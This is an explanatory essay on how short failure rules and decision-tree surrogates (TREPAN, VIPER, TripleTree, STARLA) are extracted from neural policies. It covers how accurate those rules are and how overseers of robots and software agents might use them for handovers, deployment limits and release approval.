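# How far simple rules describing where a learned policy fails can be trusted

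## What is a rule about a policy's failures, and what would an overseer use it for?

A policy is a function that chooses an action from what an agent observes. In robots, vehicles and software agents, it is now often a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error. Such a network can contain billions of numbers, and no one can tell from them where it will fail. Engineers therefore run the policy many times, record which runs fail, and fit a short description to the record, such as a small decision tree or a few if-then rules. The overseer, whoever is responsible for the machine's conduct, may use that description to decide when to step in, where to let the machine work, or whether to release it. These uses all assume that the description matches the policy's real failures.

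Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along pavements. Several times a second, its policy takes in camera images and tilt readings and returns a speed and a steering angle. An episode is one complete run, from loading to delivery, breakdown or time-out. Engineers run 2,000 episodes in a simulator and record the steepest slope on each route, the weight of the load and the result. Most of the failures involve heavy loads on steep ground, so the engineers write a rule that the policy fails when the steepest slope is above 8 degrees and the load is above 15 kg.

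The failure label is a yes-or-no verdict on each episode, and it depends on which requirement somebody chooses. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) separates functional faults, in which the agent breaks a safety requirement (a car hits an obstacle), from reward faults, in which it collects too little of the score that training maximises (a car crawls along a highway at 25 miles per hour). A car that ignores stop signs has a functional fault but may still score well, because it arrives sooner. If the delivery robot's engineers count late arrivals as failures along with tip-overs, they will probably get a different rule, perhaps one about crowded pavements.

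A policy's failure region is the set of situations in which it fails more often than some stated share of the time. The definition needs a rate because a gust of wind or a pedestrian can make two episodes with the same slope and load end differently. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a system for testing robot arms before release, draws the boundary where half of the attempts succeed. Kim mapped that boundary for a hand-scripted controller, but the definition works equally well for a neural network. With Kim's 50 percent rate, a street on which the delivery robot tips over four times in ten lies outside the failure region. A city council would want a much lower rate, which would make the region larger.

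A decision tree sorts situations by a series of threshold tests. The robot's tree might test at its root whether the slope exceeds 8 degrees and, if it does, test next whether the load exceeds 15 kg. Each path from root to leaf is one rule, and the leaf gives the prediction. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) explains that each leaf covers a rectangular box because every test compares a single feature with a single number. On a chart of slope against load, the robot's rule is a rectangle in the top right corner.

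A single failure rule predicts less than a whole tree does. In *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) write rules for simulated vehicle systems in two forms, "condition ⇒ fail" and "condition ⇒ pass". The delivery rule has the "fail" form, so it predicts nothing about gentle slopes or light loads. A tree makes a prediction at every leaf, including the leaves marked "succeeds". People easily read a single failure rule as if it were a tree and assume that everything outside the rectangle is safe.

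### Describing what the policy does, or whether it fails

A surrogate is a simple model that engineers fit to imitate or describe a more complex one. Páez writes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that simple models in the sciences usually target some phenomenon in the world, whereas a surrogate targets another model. This is true of an action surrogate, which predicts what the policy will do. It is only partly true of a failure surrogate, which predicts whether the policy will fail, because failure depends on the ground, the load and the motor as well as on the network.

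Both kinds exist in the literature. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) built small trees that predict an agent's future actions, including in a vaccine-planning task. The trees were meant for people who approve an agent's actions before it takes them and want to know what to expect. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) trains a model to predict from the set-up of the environment whether the agent will fail there. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) learned if-then failure rules for conventional control software. Under one of these rules, an aircraft autopilot that has to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds fails the test if the nose control stays at −28 or lower and the throttle at 0.1 or lower for the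 first 300 seconds. Like the delivery rule, this rule joins two thresholds with "and".

The two kinds are easy to confuse because they can look identical. An action tree for the delivery robot might also begin with a test for slopes above 8 degrees and end in a leaf marked "full power". Suppose that full power tips the robot over when the load is heavy. The tree can then reproduce the network's choice every time without containing any information about tipping. A reader who sees a simple tree with high accuracy may still assume that it describes where the robot fails. Bewley and Lawry made a related complaint about earlier work that used trees to explain agents. Those trees modelled only the agent's next action, and Bewley and Lawry considered this insufficient for many reasonable questions about its performance.

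Accuracy is measured differently for action surrogates and failure surrogates. To score an action surrogate, engineers feed the same observations to the tree and the network and count how often the two agree, a measure usually called fidelity. They can do this without moving a robot. To score a failure surrogate, they must let the episode play out and see what happens, either in the world or in a simulator. Ghazal and colleagues use their learned model only to guide the search for input changes that would prevent a failure, and they replay every candidate in the simulator, which they treat as "the source of truth".

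This difference also affects how much data is available. An episode of 600 time steps gives 600 examples of what the policy does, but only one label for whether the episode failed. If the policy fails once in a hundred episodes, the engineers collect about 60,000 action examples for each failure they observe. Action surrogates are therefore easy to fit and check, and it would be convenient if an overseer could use them to find where the policy fails.

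### Four decisions and the cost of errors in each

A failure rule can miss a failure, so that the robot tips over on a route the rule did not flag, or it can raise a false alarm on a route the robot would have managed. Recall is the share of real failures that the rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures. Moving a threshold usually improves one and worsens the other. With the slope limit at 6 degrees, for example, the delivery rule catches more tip-overs but also flags more harmless trips. The right limit depends on the decision it is meant to support.

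**Handing over to a person during a run.** Remote staff already supervise delivery robots, and Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, describes operators who each watch twenty or more. Using the rule, the software could call an operator whenever a heavily loaded robot approaches a steep street. On any single trip, a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, since it can leave a robot lying across a pavement, while a false alarm takes up a minute of an operator's time. But frequent false alarms may keep operators busy with robots that need no help, so that they miss one that does.

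Intervening can also spoil a run that was going well. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, measured this on 200 simulated household scenes, in which an AI supervisor could reword a robot's instructions or briefly take over its arm. The robot alone succeeded in 115 scenes. Under supervision it succeeded in 37 of the 85 that it had failed, and failed in 11 of the 115 that it had managed alone. Write b for the policy's success rate alone, s for the share of failures that supervision rescues, and r for the share of successes that survive it. Supervision does no net harm as long as

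r ≥ 1 − s(1 − b)/b.

With the figures from the experiment, r could have dropped to about 68 percent before the supervisor did more harm than good. For a policy that already succeeds 95 percent of the time, r would have to stay above 97.7 percent at the same rescue rate. A better policy therefore leaves less room for clumsy interventions. The formula counts all failures equally, but an overseer who fears a crash far more than a spoiled delivery can accept more spoiled deliveries.

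How much harm a false alarm does depends on the task. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five AI supervisors on software agents that handle refunds and stock for a simulated shop. Each supervisor interrupted between 1 and 8 of the 25 runs that were heading for success, and the success rate on those runs hardly changed. Nearly all the harm from a false alarm was the five-point penalty that the experimenters had set for each interruption. A sensitive alarm is easier to justify where people could get hurt. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two warning scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertain actions. An alarm that needs both scores to be high still predicts 91 percent of failures and raises fewer false alarms. The paper suggests letting either score trigger the alarm when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive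 equipment.

**Limiting the conditions of use.** The operator could ban heavy loads on steep routes. Missed failures are more serious here than in a handover, because nobody is watching on the permitted routes and the same failure can recur on every trip. The operator needs a rule of the "pass" form, and some researchers start by looking for one. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) presents a tool that infers input conditions under which a component meets its requirement, then checks whether it provably does. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) learns such conditions with decision trees.

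False alarms keep an operator from using a policy in conditions it could handle, and the loss can be large. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) trains a neural controller together with a region of conditions in which statistical tests support its safety. That region was about 6 times the size of a mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times for a simulated quadrotor. An overseer who allowed flight only in the certified region would have grounded the quadrotor in nearly all of the conditions that passed the statistical tests.

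**Approving a release.** A missed failure probably does the most harm when a release is being approved, because approval puts the same fault into every robot in the fleet at once. A false alarm leads to delay and further testing. Kim's release gate reflects this difference by requiring a robot arm to meet five thresholds together, including a grasp success rate of at least 92 percent and no collisions. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, allow continued testing as a third option besides approval and rejection. They track the risk of a false approval as results come in, and note that ten safe landings out of ten are much weaker evidence than 200 out of 200, although the success rate is the same.

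An overseer deciding whether to approve a policy could use a failure rule to estimate how much of the expected work falls inside the failure region. If only 2 percent of deliveries are both steep and heavy, the company might release the robot and send a van for those. Zolfagharian and colleagues propose using failure rules for risk analysis before deployment, but write that the rules are "not sufficient to evaluate the risk" of deploying an agent.

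Engineers can use the rule to choose what to test or retrain. False alarms do the least harm in testing. If the rule predicts failure under conditions the policy can handle, the engineers lose some computing time and can correct the rule from the results. A missed failure is more serious if they test only where the rule predicts failure, because they will never get a result that reveals the mistake. Spreading trials evenly over the conditions protects against this. Kim ran 20,000 simulated trials spread this way, then 10,000 more where success rates were between 30 and 70 percent, all in less than 14 hours on one workstation.

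Retraining is slower and more expensive, so false alarms waste more time and money. Retraining is also wasted when the failures are real but the policy is not at fault. Jodat and colleagues found such a case when they traced their autopilot rule to the aircraft's handbook. A plane with its nose down and its throttle nearly closed cannot climb, whatever the software does. Likewise, if the delivery robot's motor is too weak for 15 kg on an 8-degree slope, retraining will not help, but the rule would look the same if the policy were at fault. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on robot arms, similarly distinguishes monitoring a policy, which can prevent harm, from explaining its behaviour. It explains behaviour by tracing successes and failures to individual training demonstrations.

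### What a short rule leaves out

No operator on a street corner could use the complete log of 2,000 episodes, which contains everything the engineers recorded. The rule is useful because it is short, and the engineers made it short by leaving out most of the detail. Some of that detail, such as the exact angle at which a falling robot tips, does not matter to the overseer, but the overseer needs to know whether the rule also leaves out any failures.

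A rule can miss failures in several ways. A box with straight sides fits a curved boundary badly. In Kim's fitted equation for a robot gripper, the friction needed for a 50% chance of success rises from about 0.56 for a half-kilogram object to 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, so any single friction threshold is wrong for one of them. The engineers may not have recorded the feature that matters. If the robot also slides on wet leaves, a log of slopes and loads won't include the leaves. Limiting the tree's size removes the branches that cover the fewest episodes, and one of those may describe a rare and serious kind of failure.

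A rule can be right about every case it flags and still miss a large share of the failures. Suppose the robot fails on every steep, heavy delivery, which make up 2 percent of the work, and on 1 percent of all other deliveries. A rule that flags steep, heavy deliveries then has perfect precision, and a delivery it does not flag has a 99 percent chance of success. Yet about a third of all failures happen on unflagged deliveries. The rule would be worded the same if there were no such failures, so the overseer can find out whether they exist only by looking at episodes the rule did not flag.

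## How is a small tree extracted from a neural network?

The procedure that produces a short rule partly determines which failures the rule leaves out. Many of these procedures come from work on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories, such as patients with and without heart disease. A policy that picks one action from a short list also sorts its inputs, so engineers can apply the same procedures to policies, usually producing an action surrogate.

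### Reading the weights or querying the network

A neural network consists of layers of calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. One family of methods derives rules from the weights. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes a common version, which treats every unit as a switch, either on or off. The method finds the combinations of inputs that turn each unit on, writes these as rules, and joins the rules for all the units. Suppose one unit in the delivery robot's network turns on for heavy loads on steep slopes, another turns on for wet ground, and either can trigger the output "slow down". The joined rule is that the robot slows down if the load is heavy and the slope is steep, or if the ground is wet.

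Access to a network's weights makes it possible to prove that a rule holds, which sampling cannot do. A method by Gallant, reviewed by Craven, fixes the inputs named in a candidate rule, lets all the others take any possible value, and calculates the range of possible outputs. If the whole range falls on the predicted side, the rule holds for every case it covers, including unrecorded ones.

This certainty takes a lot of computation, because n yes-or-no features allow 3ⁿ possible "and" rules. Each rule can require a feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so twenty features already allow about 3.5 billion rules. Gallant's check also treats the units in a layer as independent, so it can reject a broad rule that is true and accept only narrower ones. Many other methods work only on specially trained networks, or on networks whose units behave like switches. Rule sets built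 unit by unit also tend to grow with the network, even if the larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

The other family of methods treats the network as a black box. Engineers feed it inputs, record the outputs and fit a tree to the pairs. This works for any network, and they can limit the tree's size in advance. However, the tree is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the network, since it may match on every input they tried and still differ on others.

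Craven compared one method from each family on the same networks. Some networks were trained to predict the stress pattern of English words, and others to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Rules from the weights agreed with the networks on 91.5 percent of test cases for word stress and 89.3 percent for promoters. The black-box method, TREPAN, reached 92.1 and 91.7 percent. Its trees for word stress contained about 72 references to features on average, compared with 662 in the rules from the weights. For promoters, both methods produced about 120. Craven had helped to develop both methods and had trained these networks in a way meant to suit the weight-based one, so the comparison was probably not biased towards TREPAN. The networks mostly had a few hundred to a few thousand weights. For a modern policy with billions, a set of rules covering every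 unit would be too long to be useful, and the methods in the rest of this section all treat the network as a black box.

### TREPAN, step by step

Craven and Shavlik introduced the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). It starts by running the network on the examples the network was trained on and replacing the recorded answers with the network's, so if the network misdiagnoses a patient, a faithful tree should make the same mistake.

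The tree begins as a single leaf and grows by splitting one leaf at a time. Ordinary methods of growing a tree soon run short of data, because each split divides the examples into smaller groups. For example, four levels of even splits leave 300 patients in groups of about 19. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs and labelling them with the network. It uses at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, to select each split.

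To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature separately from its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data. The splits higher up the branch limit which values it may draw. Drawing features separately ignores the connections between them. If the dispatcher never sends heavy parcels up steep streets, for example, TREPAN would still generate trips with heavy parcels on steep streets, and might use up splits on them.

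In Craven's thesis, generated inputs clearly made the trees more faithful on three of six tasks. On a fourth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the trees were considerably more faithful without them. Craven attributes this to known dependencies among the features. An overseer might still want to know what the delivery robot would do on a steep, heavy trip, since a new dispatcher could order one.

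Each split in a TREPAN tree can be an m-of-n test, which passes if at least m of n listed conditions hold. For the robot, a 2-of-3 test might list a slope above 8 degrees, a load above 15 kg and wet ground. An ordinary tree would need several splits to express this. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and keeps adding others, either leaving m as it is or raising it by one, as long as each addition helps the test separate the network's answers.

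The order in which the leaves are split matters most for rare failures. TREPAN gives each leaf n the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network agree. The leaf with the highest score comes next. The score is simply the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf, so splitting the highest-scoring leaf offers the largest possible gain in overall fidelity.

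Suppose 60 percent of the robot's situations fall in a leaf for gentle slopes, where the tree matches the network 95 percent of the time. That leaf scores 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Another leaf, for steep slopes with heavy loads, covers 2 percent of situations and matches the network only half the time. It scores 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, so TREPAN splits the gentle-slope leaf first. If the network chooses between two actions, a leaf's majority answer matches it at least half the time, so a leaf with 2 percent of the situations can never score above 0.01. The tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN splits that leaf.

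Craven chose this ordering because in many tasks no short tree can match the network everywhere, and Craven wanted the tree to be most faithful where inputs are most likely. This suits someone who wants to understand the network's usual behaviour, but it suits an overseer less well because the situations in which a good policy fails are often unusual.

Two rules stop the tree from growing. Under the first, a node stays a leaf if sampling shows, with high confidence, that the network gives the same answer for nearly all inputs there. Craven and Shavlik required 95 percent confidence that the most common answer covers at least 95 percent of the inputs. By the formula in Craven's thesis, about 52 identical answers in a row are enough. If the network behaves differently on 2 percent of the inputs at that node, 52 random draws have roughly a one-in-three chance of missing all of them. The second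 rule limits the tree's size. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 internal nodes, the points where the tree applies a test.

They tested the method on four real datasets. They measured fidelity and accuracy (the percentage of correct answers) on held-out test cases.

| Task | Examples | Fidelity | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Internal nodes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 11.8 |
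| DNA promoters | 468 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 10.0 |
| Party of US representatives, from their votes | 435 | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data, and they had fewer internal nodes. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 needed 155 internal nodes. But the tree and the network still disagreed on one in seven promoter cases, and the extracted trees are harder to read than their size suggests. A typical tree for protein-coding DNA in Craven's thesis has only two tests, but one of them checks whether at least 14 of 28 conditions hold.

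### Fresh samples for each branch

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) also generates inputs for the branch about to be split, but draws them from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters fitted to the training data. For the delivery robot, one cluster might contain light parcels on hilly routes and another heavy parcels on flat ones. Inputs drawn from these clusters would seldom pair a heavy parcel with a steep street, so the mixture captures a connection between weight and steepness that separate marginal distributions miss.

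To sample from a leaf's box, the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies inside the box, picks a cluster at random in proportion to that amount, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve that falls within the box. Every sample therefore lands inside the box. An older method, born-again trees, drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those outside the box. If one input in a thousand falls inside, that method needs about a million draws to get 1,000 usable samples.

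The paper proves that as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", the tree the same procedure would build from unlimited data, so repeated fits become more alike. The theorem does not show that the tree converges to the network. If the tree is limited to 31 nodes, so is the exact greedy tree, which may match a complicated network poorly however many samples the engineers draw.

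In the experiments, active sampling gave higher fidelity on every problem than CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm that used only the original inputs. The margin was often small. For a policy that drives an underpowered car out of a valley, the actively sampled tree agreed with the policy on 81.3 percent of test states, and the CART tree agreed on 78.6 percent.

Active sampling solves the shortage of data in rare branches, but the algorithm still splits common branches first because it weights the benefit of each split by the probability that an input reaches that leaf. Even if a thousand fresh samples showed that a leaf for steep, heavy trips fit badly, the algorithm could still split a slightly imperfect leaf for ordinary trips first.

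### When the tree's own actions change what comes next

A policy is harder to imitate than a classifier because its action affects the next situation, whereas a classifier's answer about one patient doesn't affect which patient comes next.

Craven also tried TREPAN on a policy, a network that Crites and Barto had trained to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network decided whether a lift should stop or carry on. From 16,623 decisions, TREPAN produced a tree with four internal nodes, which agreed with the network on 89 to 92 percent of decisions in new runs under three patterns of traffic. Where they disagreed, the network had mostly rated the two actions as about equally good, so if its ratings were right, most of the disagreements probably mattered little. But Craven scored the tree on situations that arose while the network was running the lifts. If the tree ran them,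 it would leave different passengers waiting on different floors, and would soon face situations that were not in its training data.

In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) compared two ways of growing a tree from a policy that keeps a pole upright on a simulated cart. The original policy earned the full 200 points. A tree grown with active sampling agreed with it on 86.8 percent of test states, and a CART tree on 83.8 percent. When the trees controlled the cart, the first tree earned 190 points and the CART tree 35.6. Because the agreement rates were so close, the CART tree's low score probably depended more on which states it got wrong than on how many.

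Small errors can add up because each one makes the next more likely. Suppose the network always keeps the delivery robot in the middle of the pavement, so the log contains no examples of steering away from the kerb. A tree fitted to that log lets the robot drift slightly to one side. The tree was never trained on how to steer back from there, so the robot may drift further until a wheel drops off the edge.

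An earlier algorithm called DAGGER ("dataset aggregation") deals with this by letting the imitator choose the actions. It records the states the imitator reaches, labels each one with the action the original policy would take there, adds them to the training data and fits the imitator again. The robot's log would then contain states near the kerb, along with the right way to steer out of them.

### VIPER

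DAGGER treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show with a small example that this can mislead. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. The best policy walks left and turns off just before the end, where it collects a large reward. An imitator that always goes left copies every move except the turn and earns nothing. A second imitator always goes right, disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, and collects a reward nearly as large at the other end. Counting disagreements ranks the first imitator far above the second.

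Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore concentrates on states where a mistake would be costly. It works as follows:

1. Run the network for a batch of episodes, and record each state with the action the network took.
2. Draw a training set from the record in which costly states appear more often, and fit a decision tree to it with CART.
3. Let the tree control the next batch of episodes. Record the states it reaches, each with the action the network would have taken there.
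4. Add these to the record and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight of a state s in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward expected from state s onwards if the network stays in control. Q(s, a) is the total expected if the agent takes action a once and the network controls everything after that. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action once in that state. On a wide, flat pavement the robot might expect 100 points, and 98 after its worst possible action, which gives a weight of 2. Beside a kerb it might expect 90 points, and 0 if it accelerates over the edge, so that state has a weight of 90 and is 45 times as likely as the first to enter the training set.

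Bastani and colleagues also derive a guarantee for this kind of weighting. Over an episode of T steps, the imitator's total reward falls short of the network's by at most Tε plus a small term, where ε is the average weighted error in training. The corresponding limit for DAGGER is uTε, where ε is the unweighted error and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If a single mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, u grows in proportion to T. The improvement depends on the imitator acting correctly in the states where mistakes lose the most reward, because ε now includes the size of those losses. The proof also requires a learning method with mathematical properties that decision trees lack, so the guarantee doesn't cover VIPER, although it follows the same procedure.

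The weighting made the trees much smaller. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a near-perfect score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting together.

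The size of tree needed depends heavily on the task. Three nodes were enough to balance the pole while moving the cart to the right. A simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes, and the tree still earned slightly less reward than the network. A tree that size is too large to read as a summary, and cutting it down to a readable size might lose much of the behaviour. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree cannot approximate the original policy well, the extracted tree performs poorly.

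Bastani and colleagues wanted VIPER to produce trees that could replace the network and that a computer could check for safety, although a proof about the tree does not carry over to the network. An overseer whose robot still runs on the network instead needs a description of the states that the network reaches. In the Pong experiment, VIPER ran 80 rounds of 10 games each, and the network controlled only the first 10 of those 800 games. The tree's games presumably come to resemble the network's as the tree improves, but the record also includes situations that early versions of the tree got into and the network never would have.

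The weights can also be wrong, because in practice V and Q are estimates that come from the network or its training. For networks trained without such estimates, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, so a state gets a high weight if the network gives at least one action a very low probability there. Suppose the delivery robot's network has never learned that wet leaves are slippery. It would rate all speeds on leaves about equally, so VIPER would give those states little weight and fit the tree least carefully where the network fails to account for the danger.

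### Modelling value as well as action

Bewley and Lawry built TripleTree to describe more than the next action. It needs only a log of states, actions and rewards, and never has to query the policy. Each leaf stores three predictions, namely the action, the value and the change in the state by the next time step. Value is the sum of the rewards from that moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

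Vₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …,

where R is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

A good split makes the data on each side more uniform. TripleTree measures this improvement separately for actions, values and state changes, then scores the split by a weighted sum of the three, with weights the user chooses. If all the weight is on actions, the tree is an ordinary surrogate for the agent's actions. TripleTree also records how often the agent moves from each leaf to each other leaf, so a user can trace the likely routes into a region of low value.

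Value is more closely related to failure than action is, and unlike a failure label, it is available at every time step. Bewley and Lawry set γ to 0.99 in a simulated driving task, so a crash worth −100 points lowers the value 50 steps earlier by about 60 points. A single crash therefore makes a whole stretch of road look dangerous. But because these steps all come from the same crash, they give the engineers less information than 50 separate crashes would.

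The driving task also showed how an action tree can miss danger. Bewley and Lawry grew trees with equal weight on predicting actions, value and state changes. With enough leaves, these trees predicted actions and state changes almost as well as specialised trees did, but they were noticeably worse at predicting value, because in some regions the value varied a great deal while the action stayed the same. Splitting such a region doesn't improve the fit of a tree fitted only to actions, so the region stays whole even if one side of it leads to a crash.

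Bewley and Lawry then applied TripleTree to a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They chose a tree with 450 leaves, and its prediction errors stayed well above zero. The tree still showed that the craft earned less when it approached from the right, which was unexpected because the task is symmetrical. From that side, the craft flew a wider curve and sometimes missed the landing zone. After a miss, it shuffled along the ground to the zone, losing many points without crashing. Treating low value as a sign of failure would flag these landings too, so engineers need a failure surrogate to find only the crashes.

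## How are rules for failures learned, and how accurate have they been?

Engineers can fit a failure surrogate with standard software once they have episodes with known outcomes and features that describe them. Published methods differ mainly in how they find enough failures and which features the rules can use. Both choices affect how informative the methods' accuracy scores are.

### Finding enough failures to learn from

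A policy that fails once in a hundred runs produces about 20 failures in 2,000 runs, which is too few to support several separate rules. Doing more random runs can take a long time. One of the systems that Jodat and colleagues tested takes about four and a half minutes per run, so 2,000 runs would take more than six days.

A policy fails often while it is still learning, so training provides some failures without extra runs. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* uses these failures to train a failure predictor for agents that park a car, walk or drive. A search guided by the predictor found 50 percent more failures than the previous method. However, the finished policy may no longer make the mistakes it made early in training. Zolfagharian and colleagues also use some training episodes, but reduce this problem by choosing late ones more often than early ones.

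Their own tool, STARLA, gets most of its failures from a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising episodes. They tested it on two agents, one that balances a pole on a cart and one that drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The search starts from 1,500 random episodes and favours those with a low reward, those that a separate classifier rates as likely to be faulty, and those in which the network rated its chosen action only slightly above the next best. It makes new episodes by cutting two old ones at points where the agent was in similar states and swapping the ends. Occasionally it changes a state slightly, for example by tilting the pole, and lets the agent continue from there.

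The agent might never produce a given spliced episode, so STARLA replays the final candidates and keeps only those that end in a fault. For the cart, this gave an average of 2,367 faulty episodes, compared with 1,789 from the same number of random runs. If the agent's action during replay differs from the spliced episode's, the software shows the agent the recorded state instead of the real one, and continues the replay if the agent then chooses the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues compare this to sensor noise and report that the two states were usually close. Even so, some of the collected failures may happen only when the agent receives a slightly wrong reading.

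A search can also produce situations that would never arise in use. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) limits this by keeping its search close to driving scenarios recorded in operation. It compares two versions of a driving system and looks for scenes where one version breaks an expected pattern much more than the other, such as the car keeping the same speed after a given change to the scene. It then looks for the attributes of a scene that explain the difference. This helps engineers who have just updated a system, but the explanation will leave out any flaw that both versions share to the same degree.

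Jodat and colleagues save time by predicting the results of many tests instead of running them. Each test's score is positive for a pass and negative for a failure, and it is further from zero when the result is clearer. A fast model predicts the score, and held-out tests show how large its error usually is. If the model predicts 8 and its usual error is 2, the true score probably lies between 6 and 10, so the method records a pass without running the system. If the model predicts −1, the range runs from −3 to 1 and includes both passes and failures, so the method runs the test. The method trains seven kinds of model and always uses the one with the lowest current error. On twelve subjects that were fast enough to check in full, about 1.4 percent of the labels in the resulting data were wrong.

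### Rules built from the network's own estimates

STARLA needs a compact way to describe an episode, because the cart's agent passed through about 250,000 different states. It groups states by their Q-values, the network's estimates of the total reward it will collect after each possible action. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number and d sets how coarse the groups are. With d = 1, a state whose two actions have Q-values of 41.2 and 17.5 shares a group with one at 41.9 and 17.1, since both round up to 42 and 18. This setting reduced the cart's states to 1,035 groups. Each episode then becomes a list of 1,035 yes-or-no answers about which groups the agent visited, and a decision tree learns which answers go with faults.

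One of the resulting rules is that an episode is faulty if it never visits group 5 but does visit groups 12 and 23. The rule is unusable in that form, so Zolfagharian and colleagues examined the typical positions, speeds and angles of the states in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans far to the right. The agent can keep the pole up only by pushing right, which takes the cart over the edge. In group 5, the cart is to the right but still some way from the edge, and the pole leans less, so the agent has room to recover. The rule describes episodes in which the agent reaches the edge with a badly leaning pole and never passes through the safer position.

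This makes physical sense, but it describes a failure already under way. Once the agent has visited groups 12 and 23, a person would have almost no time to intervene, and nobody can confirm that an episode never visits group 5 until the episode ends. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent's state with such rules and steering it away from dangerous actions. That would require rules about earlier states.

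The rules also use an unusual definition of failure, in which the cart leaving the track is a fault but the pole falling is normal behaviour. The agent kept the pole up for an average of only 124 of 200 time steps, but an overseer who wanted to know when it drops the pole would have to relabel the episodes and fit new rules.

Over 20 repetitions, the trees for the cart had a median precision of 98.75 percent and a median recall of 98.90 percent. For the car in the valley, where a fault means crossing the left border, the figures were 96.25 and 93 percent. These high scores depend on how the researchers assembled the test data. Half of the episodes were faulty, which makes precision higher than it would be in use if faults are rarer there. The faulty episodes came from the genetic search and the faultless ones from random runs.

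Because the two halves have different origins, the tree may partly have learned to tell searched episodes from random ones. The search joins pieces of different runs, alters states and favors episodes in which the network's output is uncertain. Any group of states that is common in such episodes would help the tree separate the two halves, even if it had nothing to do with leaving the track. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the tree on part of the data and scores it on the rest, cannot detect this problem because every part has the same mixture of searched and random episodes.

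Other results in the same paper suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The classifier that guides the search learned from random runs and training episodes, and both included faults. For the cart, the paper's counts imply that about a third of the random runs and two-fifths of the training episodes were faulty, so knowing an episode's source would have helped very little. The classifier still labelled 97 percent of held-out episodes correctly. The groups therefore carry information about faults, although this classifier combined many trees and was not a short set of rules. Because so many random runs failed, it would be easy to score the readable trees on random runs alone, which would be more informative than the published figures.

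### Rules scored on random inputs

Jodat and colleagues used a more demanding test, scoring their rules on inputs drawn at random from the allowed ranges, so the passing and failing cases came from the same process. Their 16 subjects were requirements for conventional software, 15 for aircraft and other control systems and one for a program that manages network traffic. They write that their work is "not concerned with" deep-learning models, so the results apply to neural policies only by analogy.

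On average, the rules gave the right verdict for 83 percent of inputs, caught 88 percent of failures (recall), and were right about 72 percent of the inputs they flagged as failures (precision). Rules learned from random tests alone had a recall of 83 percent and a precision of 57 percent, so the extra predicted tests mostly reduced false alarms. All these scores are well below STARLA's. The stricter test probably explains some of the gap, but it is impossible to say how much because the systems and features also differ.

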